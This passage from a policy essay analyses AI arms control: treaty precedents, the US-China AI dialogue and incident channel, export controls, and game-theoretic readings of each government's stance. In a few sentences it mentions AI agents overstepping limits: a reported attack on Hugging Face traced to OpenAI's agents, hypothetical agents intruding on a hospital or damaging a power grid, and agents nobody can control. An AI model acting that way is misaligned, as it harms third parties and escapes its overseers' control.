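The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can agree to a ban without verification, but adding inspections later proved much harder. States spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol before the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research.

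A treaty is therefore possible without verification, and the lack of it is not the main reason the Geneva talks have stalled. The United States, Russia and Israel object to new binding duties, whether or not anyone would check compliance. If they changed their minds, states could ban some autonomous weapons without inspections and hope that stigma would help enforce the ban, as it has with biological weapons. For frontier AI, rivals need assurance that the others are complying, and the failed protocol suggests that states which postpone inspections may never get them.

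### Going ahead without the military powers

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could also leave the consensus process. Campaigners against landmines did this after the parties to the conventional weapons treaty agreed to only limited restrictions in 1996. A group of states led by Canada concluded a complete ban the following year, and another group banned cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. The landmine ban still did a lot of good, since its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines and the legal trade in them almost disappeared.

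But a treaty of this kind is vulnerable when a member feels threatened by a country outside it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never been bound by it. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same pressure. For frontier AI, such a treaty would achieve less from the start, because most countries have no frontier model to give up. More than 160 countries promised to give up landmines, and many had stockpiles to destroy.

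## Will the United States and China accept limits on each other?

Most of the companies that a limit on frontier AI would restrain are in the United States or China. If either country refused to join an agreement, its companies could keep building while the other's stopped, so the other would have good reason to refuse too. Neither the Security Council nor a treaty among other countries could overcome such a refusal.

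The United States and China have discussed AI since 2024. By the end of November 2026 they had agreed to keep talking and to set up a way to warn each other about AI incidents. According to American officials, they had also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military operations. Neither is known to have accepted any limit on what its companies may develop.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

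Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023 to have their officials discuss AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides published no agreement, and no second round is known to have taken place before Biden left office.

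Biden and Xi did agree on one point in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Neither government gave up much by doing so. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and no government has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war. The statement also left a president free to order a launch because an AI system had reported incoming missiles, and it gave neither country a way to check the other's command systems.

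### A dialogue and an incident channel

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two days after its release, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described these as the first such talks under the Trump administration.

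Two trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, led the AI dialogue. They discussed AI in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, and China's commerce ministry counts this as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After the visit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

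Bessent said the dialogue might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to private groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would move them from talks to shared tests, the second of the five levels of coordination. But neither government is known to have published results from the November session or confirmed that it was held separately from the presidents' meeting that month.

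The incident channel is even less clear. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each country would have to tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 17 November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

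The word "incident" could cover very different events. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese hospital's computers, both governments would probably want to talk. If the company found in a test that its unreleased model could shut down a power grid, warning Beijing would reveal a new American capability. If somebody stole the model, Washington might suspect Beijing of the theft and be reluctant to call.

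A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about. If the July attack had hit a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the US government might have had nothing to tell China until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. An effective channel would therefore need domestic rules requiring developers to inform their own governments quickly.

Even so, a call could prevent a dangerous mistake. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. Suppose an American agent damages China's power grid, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington then calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would call after every accident, but also after half of its deliberate attacks to disguise them, the call lowers the chance that the damage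 was deliberate from one half to one third. Detailed logs would lower it further because they would be harder to fake.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. According to China's published account, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly afterwards.

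American officials made larger claims in interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters that they would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details about their contents or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Still, his tone had changed since a day earlier, when he told the other APEC leaders that he opposed any global regulation of AI.

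Bessent was more specific. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the presidents' agreement in two ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. These would be very different rules. A general who approved a week of drone attacks would satisfy the rule about major operations even if the drones chose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

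Bessent's agreement may therefore allow the autonomous weapons that diplomats were discussing in Geneva that week. A week after his interview, neither Washington nor Beijing had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Two governments' accounts

The table separates what each government has published from what its officials have only said.

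| Reported outcome | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Published | Published |
| Governments will hold talks on AI (May 2026) | Absent from the fact sheet | Announced by the foreign ministry |
| A regular dialogue and an incident channel (September 2026) | Published | Published |
| Leaders will call AI "super intelligence" (September 2026) | Published as agreed | "Respects" the American wording |
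| Minimum or joint guardrails (November 2026) | Trump's remarks | No confirmation known |
| Humans take part in major military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | Published statement covers human control of AI in general |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two September texts together, and they are almost identical except for the name of the technology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new name. The name hardly matters, but the episode is a reason for caution about Shenzhen, because Washington had already presented the new name as a joint decision when Beijing described it as an American preference.

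The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower than the military rule Bessent described, but it has more standing because both governments put it in writing. An American diplomat could quote Beijing's own words to a Chinese official, which nobody can yet do with the Shenzhen guardrails.

The leaders also described their purpose differently. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. In Washington, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's language was more cautious than Trump's, but it did not commit China to stop or delay any project. China also wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, which the United States rejects.

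### Chip controls in the same week

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips. Companies in China already needed a licence to buy them, but they could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rules are meant to close that gap. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

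Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because they wanted to build their own. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, though he admitted that China would then make its own.

Export controls are the strongest limit either country has placed on the other's frontier AI, and China never accepted them. American officials believe the controls preserve a lead that protects the United States. Even if they are right, the controls can make an agreement harder to reach. They give China a reason to make its own chips, and the more it makes, the less inspectors can learn by tracking sales from Nvidia and its suppliers. They also give fresh evidence to Chinese officials who already suspect that Washington wants to hold their country back.

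In the small-danger example, a penalty would make care the better choice only if a country could avoid the penalty by being careful. The controls could in principle work this way, but the United States is not known to have offered China better chips in return for safer development. A Chinese company that paused a dangerous project would therefore face the same restrictions as one that carried on.

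China can also apply pressure by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had suspended a ban on these exports, but NDTV reported that the suspension would expire later in November. Fudan University researchers expected the AI talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls because trade teams coordinate the talks. They saw this as an advantage, since those teams meet often. But a quarrel about minerals or tariffs could interrupt the talks on safety.

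Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026) reports that Washington has proposed new duties of up to 20 per cent on Chinese goods. As of the end of November, neither government is known to have announced plans for an AI agreement at the summit.

### Two readings of the private channel

Hopeful observers say arms control usually begins with this kind of channel. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Thomas Greminger, who heads that Geneva security centre, argues that rivals do not need to trust each other to contain a danger that threatens both, because self-preservation is enough of a motive. He points to past cooperation on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and cybercrime.

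*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in India's Tribune, is more suspicious of the channel. It describes the channel as a private room with everyone else absent, in contrast to the leaders' call for control of frontier AI, which neither power signed. It warns that the two powers might eventually use their dialogue to write rules for other countries.

Both readings refer to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of the Soviet leader's most important messages took almost twelve hours to reach the White House. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which was working by the end of August. It used teleprinters rather than the red telephone many people imagine.

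An AI channel between the United States and China could start without a list of incidents, as the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union did. The 1963 hotline agreement provided the link "for use in time of emergency" but did not define an emergency. Washington and Moscow did not promise to notify each other of particular events, such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, until 1971. The Tribune therefore overstates the difference when it argues that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, while no shared definition exists for AI. But the 1963 agreement did make each government responsible for keeping the link running and delivering messages promptly to its leader, and the published accounts of the AI channel describe no practical arrangements of this kind.

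The hotline gives only modest support to the hope that a communication channel leads to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, after years of negotiation and before the hotline was working, so the hotline can hardly have caused the ban. The missile crisis pushed them towards both agreements. They first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, and by then the Soviet stockpile of warheads had more than tripled. A similar delay would put the first US–China limit on AI in 2035. That would be three years before Ord's median date for transformative AI, but much too late if the faster forecasts are right.

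Cold War history also counts against the charge that private talks replace wider rules, because private talks between the powers led to wider treaties. The partial test ban was open to every country, and more than 100 joined. American and Soviet diplomats then did much of the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which favoured the existing nuclear powers by exempting them. The Tribune's fear of a duopoly therefore has a good precedent, although the treaty probably did prevent several countries from building a bomb.

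There is no sign yet that the AI channel has displaced any broader agreement. The United States opposed global rules long before September 2026, and China still supports a role for the UN. Cancelling the channel would probably not make the United States more willing to accept an international regulator.

Relations between the United States and China offer closer comparisons. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal business secrets through hacking, and they set up regular talks and a hotline for disputes. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell, though the decline had begun before the promise, and the United States had been threatening sanctions. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a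 call from his American counterpart, even though the two governments had a link for such calls.

### What danger does each government act on?

The United States and China each treat some dangers of AI differently from others. On nuclear launch decisions, both act as if they were in the great-danger case of the two-developer example, where care is better whatever the rival does. Preventing terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons is similar, because either country could be the victim. Agreements on these subjects need little verification, so they may well come first. They also change what governments do the least, because each government already has reason to act as the agreements require.

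On developing frontier AI, Trump's talk of a race that one country will win fits the small-danger case better. But the example doesn't predict his rejection of international control in principle, because both racers in the small-danger table would prefer an enforced agreement, which gives them 3 points each instead of 1. A government that expects to win may prefer to race. If American officials expected 3.2 points from a race against China, they would refuse even a perfectly enforced limit, while China, still expecting 1 point from the race, would accept it.

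The officials could choose differently if they came to see the danger as middling rather than small. If both countries raced, each would then lose one more point than in the small case, so the officials would expect 2.2 points from the race. They would prefer a common limit, worth 3 points, even though they still expected to win. They would also need assurance that China was keeping to the limit.

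Bessent's reasoning is closer to this middle case. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Somebody who thinks the danger is real and China is racing anyway will choose to race too. This leads to the same policy as Trump's view, but good evidence that China was holding back could change it.

China's public position fits the middling case as well, since Xi calls for coordination and human control while Chinese companies continue to build. That is weak evidence of what Beijing believes, because a shared limit favours whichever country is behind. Beijing could show it was serious by offering a significant concession, such as letting American inspectors visit one of its large data centres or sharing test results for an unreleased model. Washington could make the same offer. Neither government is known to have made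 one.
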